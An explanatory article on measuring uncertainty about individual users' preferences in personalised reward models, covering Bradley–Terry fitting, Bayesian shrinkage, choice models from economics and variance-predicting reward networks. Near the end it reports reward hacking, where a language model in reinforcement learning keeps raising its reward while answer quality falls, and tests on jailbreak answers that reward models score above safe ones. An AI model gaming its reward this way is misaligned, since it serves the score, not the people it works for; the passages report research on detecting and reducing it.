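# Uncertainty about individual users' preferences in reward modelling

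## How a reward model is fitted to one person

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a question and a possible answer and returns a number called the reward. The reward should be higher the more a person would like the answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models in place of human judges because people cannot read and mark every answer a model produces in training. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

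Most reward models score answers by the preferences of people in general. A personalised reward model scores them as one particular user would, usually based on only a handful of her choices. Its estimate of her preferences may therefore be badly wrong, and the score alone does not show how uncertain that estimate is. Research on uncertainty in personalised reward modelling tries to measure this uncertainty and give less weight to uncertain predictions.

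### From choices to scores

A reward model for one person is fitted to her pairwise comparisons. In each comparison, she reads a prompt x and two answers, and picks one. Her choice is recorded as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻), where y⁺ is the answer she chose and y⁻ the one she rejected. She doesn't have to score the answers because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model only has to rank the pairs correctly. The textbook also warns against treating these records as ground truth, since people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may judge the same pair differently.

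To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability of the observed choice as

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts a coin toss. A gap of 1 in favour of an answer gives it a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The model thus has room for error built in: a person may pick the answer she likes less, and she does so more often when the two are close.

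The formula depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that comparisons also carry little information about the scale of the rewards. Rewards learned for different users can have very different scales, which makes it harder to train one system on all of them.

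Fitting the model means adjusting r until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all recorded comparisons, of the log loss

L = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores it 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Each comparison pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The choices that the model found least likely therefore change it most. This happens whether the model was wrong about the person or the person clicked carelessly, because the loss is the same either way.

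Developers then use the fitted reward in one of two ways, both described in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Both methods select for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model has scored too high by mistake. This makes an error in the reward worse than an error in a forecast that nobody acts on.

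### One model for everybody

A pooled reward model is fitted to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. Suppose a prompt has a formal answer and a casual answer, and user A always picks the formal one while user B always picks the casual one. If d is the formal answer's reward minus the casual answer's, the two users together contribute a loss of −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0. The pooled model therefore gives both answers the same reward, even though each user consistently prefers one of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of users to motivate its method.

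Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. If these tastes are firm, a system that tailors its answers to each user can satisfy everyone.

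*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. It depends on how often people prefer an answer but not on how much the answer matters to them, so the common description of pooling as "averaging" people's preferences is only loosely true. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the poorer students lose information they may need to get to college.

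*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap between the rewards pooled models gave to two answers was similar whether people agreed or disagreed about which was better. This might be partly because developers usually reduce several people's judgments to a majority vote before training, but the pattern persisted when the researchers trained on every individual judgment. So d = 0 describes a perfectly fitted model on evenly divided data, while an actual pooled model may score the formal answer well above the other, which leaves User B no better off.

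### Shared scoring functions and personal weights

The obvious remedy, a separate reward model for each person, runs out of data at once. In PRISM, a dataset of individual people's feedback on chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user, which is nowhere near enough to train a neural network. The usual compromise is to factorise the reward:

r_u(x,y) = w_u·φ(x,y) = w_u,1 φ₁(x,y) + … + w_u,K φ_K(x,y).

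Here φ₁ to φ_K are the basis reward functions, a small set of scoring functions that all users share. The user weights w_u set how much each function counts for user u. The basis reward functions hold nearly all the parameters and are learned from everyone's data, so each user's own data only have to determine K weights. Barreto and colleagues proposed this design at about the same time as two other groups. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) still uses this design and puts the resulting reward gap into the Bradley–Terry formula.

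For example, suppose φ₁ measures formality, φ₂ measures warmth, and the two answers from before receive the following scores.

| | φ₁ (formality) | φ₂ (warmth) | Reward for A, weights (0.9, 0.1) | Reward for B, weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal answer | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Casual answer | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

For user A, the formal answer's reward is higher by 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, so the predicted chance that she picks it is σ(1.6), or 83%. For user B, it is lower by 1.6, and the chance is 17%. Someone with weights (0.5, 0.5) would give both answers a reward of 2, so the chance would be 50%, as in the pooled model. The two scoring functions are the same in all three cases.

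In real systems, training finds the K basis reward functions that best explain the comparisons, and researchers then label them with names such as "formality" if they can. Users only need to choose between answers, which helps because people often cannot say why they prefer one to another. Designs differ in which weights they permit. Lee and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, as in the table, while Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, so that a user can dislike a trait.

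To train and test such a model, Lee and colleagues split each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set that do not overlap. The method infers the user's preferences from the reference set, and the personalised reward must then predict her choices in the target set. Without the split, a method could score well by reproducing the choices it had been given.

A seen user is one whose comparisons were used in training, while an unseen user is known only through a reference set supplied after the basis reward functions are fixed. The unseen user is the harder case and, for any widely used product, the more common one. Other people's choices shaped the basis functions, so if she cares about something those choices didn't reflect, no weighting of the functions can express it. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the error that such a model makes across the whole population, including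 unseen users. The bound approaches zero as the number of people in the training data grows, but if that number is fixed, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each person supplies.

### Noise, disagreement and ignorance

Papers on this subject use "uncertainty" for at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is noise in a single person's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, ten participants judged 75 identical pairs again after three days. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. This pattern is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, though ten people is a small sample. If ties are ignored, someone who picks her favoured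 answer with probability 0.8 on each occasion would also agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. On that reading, even a perfect model of her would mispredict one choice in five.

Some inconsistent ratings may reflect the lack of a settled preference rather than noise around one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a participant in PRISM who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that in cases like this there was probably no preference to measure, and that researchers should check for one before personalising anything. They chose this example because it is extreme, but collecting more of a person's choices will not reveal a stable preference if she has none.

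People may disagree with each other even when each person is perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They traced most of the disagreements to matters such as length, format and ambiguous prompts, and few to outright mistakes by annotators. If the data doesn't record who made each choice, disagreement can look exactly like noise. For example, if 60% of the choices favour the formal answer, everyone may lean slightly towards it, or 60% of people may insist on it while the rest cannot stand it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences behind them. Any personalised method therefore first needs a record of who chose what.

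The remaining kind of uncertainty comes from having little data about one person. Suppose a new user makes a single choice in the worked example and picks the formal answer. Someone with weights (0.9, 0.1) would pick it 83% of the time, someone with weights (0.6, 0.4) 60% of the time, and someone who leans towards the casual, with weights (0.3, 0.7), 31% of the time, so one choice hardly distinguishes between them. The user's own tastes may be definite even though the model has little information about them. More comparisons from her will reduce this uncertainty, but they will not make her choices less erratic or bring her into agreement with other people. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic and the irreducible noise in the choices aleatoric. *RewardUQ* draws the same distinction, but the unknown there is a reward common to everyone.

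Personalised methods with uncertainty estimates address this kind of ignorance by replacing the point estimate, a single best value for w_u, with a probability distribution over its possible values. The distribution after taking the data into account is called the posterior. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for instance, uses a posterior over one user's weights to show which trade-offs remain plausible after limited feedback. The mean and variance usually summarise such a distribution. The mean is the average of the possible values, each counted in proportion to its probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is small when the plausible values are close together and large when they are spread out. A point estimate of 0.6 for the weight on formality looks the same after two comparisons as after two hundred, but the variance should be much larger after two.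 A Gaussian is the familiar bell-shaped distribution, which its mean and variance determine completely.

In practice, the methods often mix ignorance with other kinds of uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both the identity of the person choosing and her momentary lapses as "hidden context", so a wide distribution in their model may reflect either disagreement or noise. Lee and colleagues model individual users, but they attribute a user's uncertainty both to scarce data and to the diversity of her own preferences. On their account, someone whose choices range over several styles should receive a wider distribution than someone who keeps to one. This is sensible after five comparisons, because mixed evidence leaves more possibilities open, but less clearly so after five hundred. A user who reliably wants formal answers for work and casual ones at home has varied tastes, but by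 then the model may have little left to learn about them.

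## Why a few choices do not settle a person's preferences: statistical answers before language models

### Three choices in a row

A new user might make only three comparisons, each between two answers that are alike except that one is one unit more formal, and pick the more formal answer every time. If her reward for an answer is w times its formality, the Bradley–Terry model gives each choice a probability of σ(w), and all three together a probability of σ(w)³.

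Reward models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weight that makes the observed choices most probable. Here no finite weight does this, because a larger one always makes the choices more probable. A weight of 1 gives the three choices a probability of 39%, a weight of 3 gives them 86%, and a weight of 10 gives them 99.99%. The estimate therefore grows without limit, which amounts to predicting that she will never pick the less formal answer. A program that searches for the maximum in small steps will report a finite number, but that number depends mainly on when the search stopped.

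A second user has made 30 comparisons of the same kind and picked the more formal answer in 24 of them. Her maximum-likelihood weight satisfies σ(w) = 24/30, so w = 1.39. The estimates therefore imply that the user who made three choices has an unlimited taste for formality, while the user who made thirty has a moderate one. Yet someone with the second user's preferences would pick the formal answer three times out of three about half the time, since 0.8³ = 0.51.

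A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for w that describes what one would expect before seeing any of the user's choices. Take a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the standard normal distribution. It favours neither direction and puts 95% of people between about −2 and 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the choices to give the posterior, whose logarithm for the first user is, apart from a constant,

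3 log σ(w) − w²/2.

The first term keeps rising with w, while the second pulls w back towards zero. They balance where 3(1 − σ(w)) = w, at about w = 0.88. The Laplace approximation estimates the spread by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The curvature is 3σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) + 1 = 1.62. The Gaussian's variance is the inverse of the curvature, so its standard deviation is 1/√1.62, or about 0.79.

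| | 3 formal choices out of 3 | 24 formal choices out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood weight | infinite | 1.39 |
| Most probable weight under the prior | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Chance that the weight is below zero | about 13% | about 0.2% |

The second user now has the higher weight, as common sense would suggest. The probability that the first user actually prefers casual answers, despite her three choices, is about one in eight.

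These estimates depend heavily on the prior, so it matters a great deal where the prior comes from. If its standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the first user's most probable weight would rise from 0.88 to 2.35, but the second user's would rise only from 1.16 to 1.36. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, describe the same difficulty with shoppers. Many households never buy some of the brands on offer, and for them the usual choice models have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, so conclusions about these households depend largely on the prior.

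### Directions the comparisons never test

More comparisons can determine a user's weights only if the answers differ in enough different ways. In the earlier worked example, the formal answer scored 2 points higher than the casual one on formality and 2 points lower on warmth, so the reward gap for a user with weights w₁ and w₂ is 2w₁ − 2w₂. Adding 5 to both weights changes neither that gap nor the probability of any choice. A thousand comparisons of this kind would give a precise estimate of w₁ − w₂ but no information about w₁ + w₂. The system could then only guess whether the user would prefer an answer scoring (3, 3) to one scoring (1, 1), because the gap between those is 2w₁ + 2w₂.

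A user's weights w affect the probability of a choice only through w·d, where d is the difference between the two answers' feature scores. If two sets of weights give the same w·d for every pair she saw, her choices give no evidence for one over the other. *The Missing Coefficients*, which samples from a posterior over reward weights, therefore warns that the number of comparisons alone does not determine how uncertain the weights are.

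There are two ways to fill the gap without new questions. One is to require the weights to sum to 1, as Lee and colleagues' model does. With two features, this rule supplies the missing number, whether or not it is true of the user. The other is to use what is known about people in general. If most people who like formality dislike warmth, a prior that includes this correlation lets evidence about the user's weight on formality shift the estimate of their weight on warmth. This is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar user, but it relies on evidence from other people.

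### Borrowing from other people

Economists and marketing researchers faced these problems long before language models. They wanted to know how much price, brand and other product attributes mattered to each customer, but had very little data on each customer. Rossi and Allenby write that household purchase records rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category. Researchers in their field responded by estimating how tastes vary across the population and using that distribution as the prior for each person's tastes.

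In economics the standard version is the mixed logit model. A logit model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among more than two options, and "mixed" means that the weights vary from person to person according to a population distribution, often a Gaussian. Train (2010), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, a chapter of his textbook on choice models, uses the example of anglers choosing where to fish. Some like a site with a campground and others avoid it, and a population distribution describes the mix without telling us where any particular angler stands. For that one needs her own past choices and Bayes' rule:

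h(w | her choices) = P(her choices | w) g(w) / P(her choices),

where g is the population distribution and h is her posterior.

Suppose the population contains equal numbers of the three types of user described earlier, who would pick the formal answer 83%, 60% and 31% of the time. After one formal choice, a new user has a 48% chance of being the first type, 34% of being the second and 18% of being the third. After three formal choices, the figures are 70%, 26% and 4%. A real mixed logit does the same calculation with thousands of possible weight vectors drawn from the population distribution, and counts a vector more heavily if it makes the person's choices more likely.

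Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested how quickly this works. They simulated customers whose true weights they knew and compared those weights with the posterior means. With no observed choices, the average error was 0.8, on a scale where the population's standard deviation was 1. One choice reduced it to about 0.72, ten to 0.45, twenty to 0.35 and fifty to 0.25. This was close to a best case, since the simulation used the correct population distribution and the right form of model. Adding more customers would not have removed the remaining error because, as Train points out, a person's posterior mean does not become equal to her own weights if her choices are fixed.

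They then applied the method to 361 real customers, who had each made 8 to 12 choices among hypothetical electricity suppliers. The suppliers differed in price, contract length, familiarity and whether rates changed by time of day or season. The researchers held back each customer's last choice and predicted it from the others. The model gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.35 when it used only the population distribution, and 0.50 when it also used the customer's earlier choices. This is a large gain from about ten observations. However, using the earlier choices lowered this probability for 101 of the 361 customers, by 0.11 on average. Revelt and Train suggest that the last choice may have involved trade-offs that the earlier ones had not tested, which is the problem of untested directions again. They also mention attributes left out of the model and customers who answered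 erratically.

Predictions from each customer's mean weights alone gave the chosen supplier a slightly higher average probability than predictions that used the whole posterior. Revelt and Train thought that the posteriors might overstate the uncertainty, or that the difference might come from the curved shape of the probability formula. But the result is weak evidence against using the whole posterior, because the average probability of the chosen option also rewards overconfidence. Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives A 70% will average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on this measure, while one who gives A 100% will average 0.70. Under the log loss, the second forecaster would incur an infinite loss the first time the person picked B.

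### How far to pull an estimate

What the population does to an individual's estimate is easiest to see when the data are ratings with Gaussian noise. Suppose that users' true preferences have mean μ and variance τ² across the population. One user has given n ratings, each equal to her true preference plus noise of variance s², and their average is m. Her posterior mean is then

B·m + (1 − B)·μ, with B = τ²/(τ² + s²/n).

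B, the weight on the individual's own data, depends on how much people really differ (τ²) relative to the likely error in the average of n noisy ratings (s²/n). *Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, a textbook chapter about choices between lotteries, recommends the same comparison of variation between people with variation within a person's answers. It presents this as a compromise between one pooled model and a separate model for each person.

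For a numerical case, let μ = 1, τ² = 1 and s² = 4, and let the user's ratings average 3.

| Number of ratings | Weight on her own data, B | Estimate of her preference | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Statisticians use the term shrinkage for this pull towards the population mean. Her own average is 3 in every row, but after one rating the estimate moves only a fifth of the way from the population mean to 3. The remaining variance is (1 − B)τ², so B determines both how much weight her data gets and how uncertain the estimate remains.

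Shrinkage therefore already down-weights unreliable estimates. A user with one erratic rating gets nearly the same estimate as the average person, without a separate rule for handling uncertainty. A training method that starts from shrunken estimates and then discounts them again because their variance is large may be correcting for the same uncertainty twice.

The same arithmetic works approximately for choices, although their noise isn't Gaussian. In the three-choice example, the data contribute 0.62 of the total curvature of 1.62 and the prior contributes 1, so the user's own data count for about 38% of the estimate. For the user with 30 choices the share is 84%, and her most probable weight of 1.16 is indeed about 84% of her maximum-likelihood weight.

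In practice nobody knows μ and τ², so a hierarchical Bayes model gives them priors of their own. To fit the model, a program starts with a guess at the population distribution and draws plausible weights for each person given that guess and the person's choices. It then draws a new population distribution given everyone's weights, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. Together the draws represent the posterior for both the population and each individual. The more alike people turn out to be, the smaller the estimate of τ² and the more strongly each person's estimated weights are pulled towards the mean. Rossi and Allenby trace this "adaptive shrinkage" to work by Bradley Efron and Carl Morris in 1975.

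*Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, a 1996 study, tested how little data per person a hierarchical model needs. Conjoint analysis is a survey method in which people evaluate made-up products so that researchers can work out how much they value each attribute. Ordinary regression on one person's answers requires more answers than there are attributes. The researchers deleted responses at random from complete questionnaires and found that the hierarchical model still recovered individual weights when too few answers remained for ordinary regression. They also showed mathematically that, on a fixed budget, asking more people fewer questions gives a better estimate of how tastes are distributed when tastes vary a lot compared with the noise, though a particular user is still better off answering more questions herself.

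The assumed shape of the population distribution also affects the estimates. A Gaussian treats extreme tastes as very rare, so the estimate for a person with unusual tastes is pulled strongly towards the population average. Rossi and Allenby note that if a population contains two opposed groups, a Gaussian prior may pull both towards the middle until the split disappears from the estimates. They recommend a mixture of several Gaussians, which can have more than one peak. This is a serious problem for personalised reward models because people with unusual preferences have the most to gain from personalisation, and those among them who supply only a few comparisons would be the first to lose it.

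### Unknown reward functions

The models above assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of listed attributes. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped that assumption and put a Gaussian process prior on the reward function itself. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The modeller chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. In Chu and Ghahramani's simplest kernel, the correlation is close to 1 for items with similar features and falls towards 0 as the features become less similar. Evidence that a person likes one item therefore raises the predicted reward of similar items but has little effect on predictions for very different ones.

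The fitting resembles the three-choice example on a larger scale. The method finds the most probable scores for all the compared items and applies the Laplace approximation around them. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this search is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. They used a Gaussian noise model in place of the sigmoid, which gives a neat formula for a new pair of items r and s:

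P(r ≻ s) = Φ((μ_r − μ_s)/√(2σ² + v)).

Here μ_r and μ_s are the items' expected scores, σ² is the noise variance for each item, v is the variance of the gap between the two scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the expected gap is 1 and 2σ² = 1. With no uncertainty about either score (v = 0), r has an 84% chance of being preferred. With v = 3 the chance falls to 69%, and it approaches 50% as v grows.

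This softening differs from the shrinkage described earlier. Shrinkage moves the estimated preference towards the population average, which may strongly favour one answer, while softening moves the predicted probability towards one half. A consistent Bayesian model does both, and the posterior determines how much of each. Weakening predictions further needs another justification, such as knowing that the posterior is too narrow.

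*Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszar and colleagues, 2012) extended the original method from one set of preferences to those of many users by looking for shared structure in their behaviour. It could also use information about the users where available. It combined Gaussian processes with dimensionality reduction, describing many users' preferences by a small number of underlying patterns. This is similar to using basis reward functions and user weights, and it included a probability distribution from the start. *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning* gave each user a latent utility function in a related model and ran it on datasets of up to about 3 million observations.

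Such models can also describe people whose preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a framework for modelling people who cannot tell nearly equal options apart and people with several conflicting utilities. The user who wants formal answers at work and casual ones at home might fit the second description, unless her prompts make clear which she needs.

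### Choosing the next question

A posterior also helps in choosing what to ask next. After the user's three formal choices, the variance of her weight on formality is about 0.62, and a fourth question about formality would reduce it to about 0.55. Suppose she also has a weight on warmth, with the same standard normal prior and no data. A first question about warmth would reduce that weight's variance from 1 to about 0.8, nearly three times as large a drop. A system with only a point estimate for each weight could not make this comparison.

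Chu and Ghahramani proposed choosing the comparison expected to reduce the posterior's uncertainty the most, but left it for future work. Houlsby and colleagues included a strategy of this kind, known as active learning, in their multi-user model. Salimans, Paquet and Graepel, in *Collaborative Learning of Preference Relations*, did the same for product recommendations, and tested their model's predictions on a dataset of people's sushi rankings.

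Researchers in robotics took a similar approach because a robot's designer often finds it hard to write down what counts as good behaviour. A person can instead watch two short motions and say which is better. *The Missing Coefficients* credits Erdem Bıyık, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, in work from 2018 and 2020, with using Bayesian inference to estimate the reward weights and their uncertainty. Sadigh and others had published a method for choosing which motions to compare in 2017. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2017 method among earlier ones that it describes as either practical but without guarantees or well-founded but computationally demanding.

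Their own method chooses informative questions without a full posterior. It is designed for a system that generates images from text, and assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A comparison with feature difference d gives information p(1 − p)ddᵀ about the weights, where p is the probability that the user picks the first option. The matrix ddᵀ records which direction in the space of weights the question tests, and p(1 − p) is largest when both options are equally likely to be picked. Since p depends on the unknown weights, the researchers set it to ½ when planning the questions, then chose a set that together covered the weights well. This method needed fewer questions than random selection in tests with artificial users and with the language model GPT-4.1-mini standing in for a person.

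Active learning helps only if the developer controls which comparisons the user sees. Many personalised reward models have to learn from whatever comparisons a user happened to make, which may all test the same direction.

### What a neural reward model lacks

These methods all use features that somebody fixed beforehand. In the electricity study, the features were prices and contract lengths, and there were only a few weights per customer. A neural reward model has to learn its basis reward functions from the same comparisons that it uses to infer the weights, and this undermines the prior on those weights. Multiplying a learned feature by 10 and dividing every user's weight on it by 10 changes no reward, but it changes what a standard normal prior on the weights means. In the three-choice example, the predicted chance that the user picks the more formal answer next time is 71% at the most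 probable weight. If we rescale formality so that the answers differ by 10 units and keep the same prior, the same three choices give 99%. A researcher can judge whether a prior is sensible when the feature is a price in cents, but with a learned feature, the amount of shrinkage may depend on an arbitrary choice of units unless something in the training fixes the scale.

Computation is the other obstacle. The hierarchical samplers revisit every person thousands of times, which is practical when each person has five weights but not for a network with billions of parameters, whose features change at every training step. Variational encoders avoid the repeated sampling by using a network to output a user's distribution directly. With Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process method, computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand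 times as much computation. A shop can have thousands of customers comparing the same few hundred products, but a language model writes new answers for almost every comparison, so the number of items grows with the number of comparisons.

A common compromise is to train the basis reward functions first, freeze them, and put a distribution only on the K user weights. This makes the problem small again, but it treats the frozen functions as certainly correct. Rossi and Allenby criticise two-stage procedures in general because uncertainty from the first stage is hard to carry into the second. For example, if the function labelled "formality" actually responds to length on some kinds of prompt, the reward computed from it can be wrong even when a user's weight on it has a very small variance.

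## Reward models that predict a mean and a variance, from 2023

A neural reward model can avoid repeated sampling by outputting a variance along with the reward. This requires only a second output unit, called a variance head, and a loss that trains both outputs on ordinary comparisons. Several groups have built such models since 2023, but they disagree about what the variance means. A proof from 2026 shows that comparisons alone may not determine the size of the variance.

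### Distributional Preference Learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to detect hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the person is or what instructions they were following. Their method, Distributional Preference Learning, gives each answer a distribution of rewards meant to cover the values the answer would have as the hidden context varies.

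In the mean-and-variance version, this distribution is a Gaussian, and the network outputs its mean μ and standard deviation s. The predicted probability that people choose answer a over answer b is the chance that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's:

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)).

Training minimises the log loss, as with an ordinary reward model. Chu and Ghahramani's formula is nearly the same, but part of its variance comes from having little data and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that the distributions may stay wide even with unlimited data.

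The categorical version replaces the Gaussian with ten evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1, and the network gives each a probability. The chance that a beats b is the probability that a's reward is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can describe an answer that people either love or hate by putting half the probability near 0 and half near 1, whereas a Gaussian would peak in the middle, at a reward that fits neither group.

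The researchers first tried the method on artificial data in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth that number to everyone, while those above were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The model correctly gave high variance to the options above 0.8.

For a realistic test, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer the instruction from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, which made the hidden context stronger than in the original data.

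They summarised the results with r², the variance of the answers' means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. A low r² suggests that hidden context accounts for much of the variation in reward. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, but their values differ so much on the same data that the absolute figures mean little.

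The spread also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers took 187 pairs of a safe and a harmful answer and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so in 25.1% of pairs. The two distributional models did worse when judged by their means, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The researchers then scored each answer by the reward it would fall below only 1% of the time, which for a Gaussian is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. This reduced the rates to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for the categorical one. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.4% to 66.4% for the first and stayed at 66.2% for the second. The method works because harmful answers tend to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gives them a wide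 spread.

### A spread across people

This spread is of limited use for personalisation because it describes how an answer's value varies across the population. Users A and B from the first worked example value the formal answer at 2.8 and 1.2, and the casual answer at 1.2 and 2.8. Across the two users, each answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that recovered these figures perfectly would capture the disagreement about both answers but, like a pooled model, would still give each user a 50% chance of preferring either one. Ranking by a low quantile could even serve these users worse, by placing an answer worth 1.5 to everybody above the formal answer that A wants.

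The formula also ignores that the same person judges both answers. Suppose every user values a slightly worse copy of the formal answer 0.5 less than the original. If users always pick the answer they value more, all of them pick the original. But the formula predicts that only Φ(0.5/√(0.8² + 0.8²)), or 67%, will do so, because it in effect compares one random person's reward for the original with another random person's reward for the copy. Training on such pairs therefore makes the predicted spreads too small or the predicted gap between the means too large.

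### Later models with variance heads

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, kept the Bradley–Terry sigmoid and averaged it over the possible reward gaps:

P(a ≻ b) = E[σ(z)], where z is Gaussian with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance s_a² + s_b².

This average is hard to calculate exactly, so the program estimates it from random draws of z. When the mean gap is 2, a variance of 4 lowers the probability from 88% to about 78%.

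Sun and colleagues argue that a variance means little until one compares it with the distances between answers. A standard deviation of 10 hardly matters if the means lie 10,000 apart, while a standard deviation of 1 matters a lot if they lie 1 apart. They therefore measure how much two reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(2s_a s_b/(s_a² + s_b²)) · exp(−(μ_a − μ_b)²/(4(s_a² + s_b²))).

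The overlap equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. It is practically 0 in the first case just described and 0.88 in the second. An answer's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other answers. One drawback is that an answer of ordinary quality overlaps with more of the others than an exceptionally good or bad one with the same variance, so it counts as more uncertain.

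They first tested the measure by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should, because consistently reversed labels are as predictable as correct ones. They also tested it on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese material unlike the training data, where uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on familiar chat prompts. This is encouraging, but the increase may not come from the variance head, because overlap also increases if the model gives unfamiliar answers similar mean rewards.

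They then used the measure in reinforcement learning, subtracting a multiple of each answer's uncertainty from its mean reward. With an ordinary reward model, quality began to fall after about 1,500 training steps even though the language model was still being trained to raise its reward, a failure known as reward hacking. With the penalty, the decline began at around 3,000 steps, after a higher peak. They judged quality with a second reward model trained on the other half of the preference data, so it may share some of the first model's mistakes.

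Work on query suggestion, where a system proposes questions for the user to ask next, also used a Gaussian reward model in 2025. *Probabilistic Reward Model with Inherent Structural Modeling* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of Gaussians. The model has several scoring heads, called experts, each with its own mean and variance. In the first stage of training, the experts learn from comparisons, and a high variance weakens an expert's response to a pair. In the second stage, the experts are frozen and a router learns how much weight to give each one, based on the prompt and any added context, such as a description of the criteria for judging the answer.

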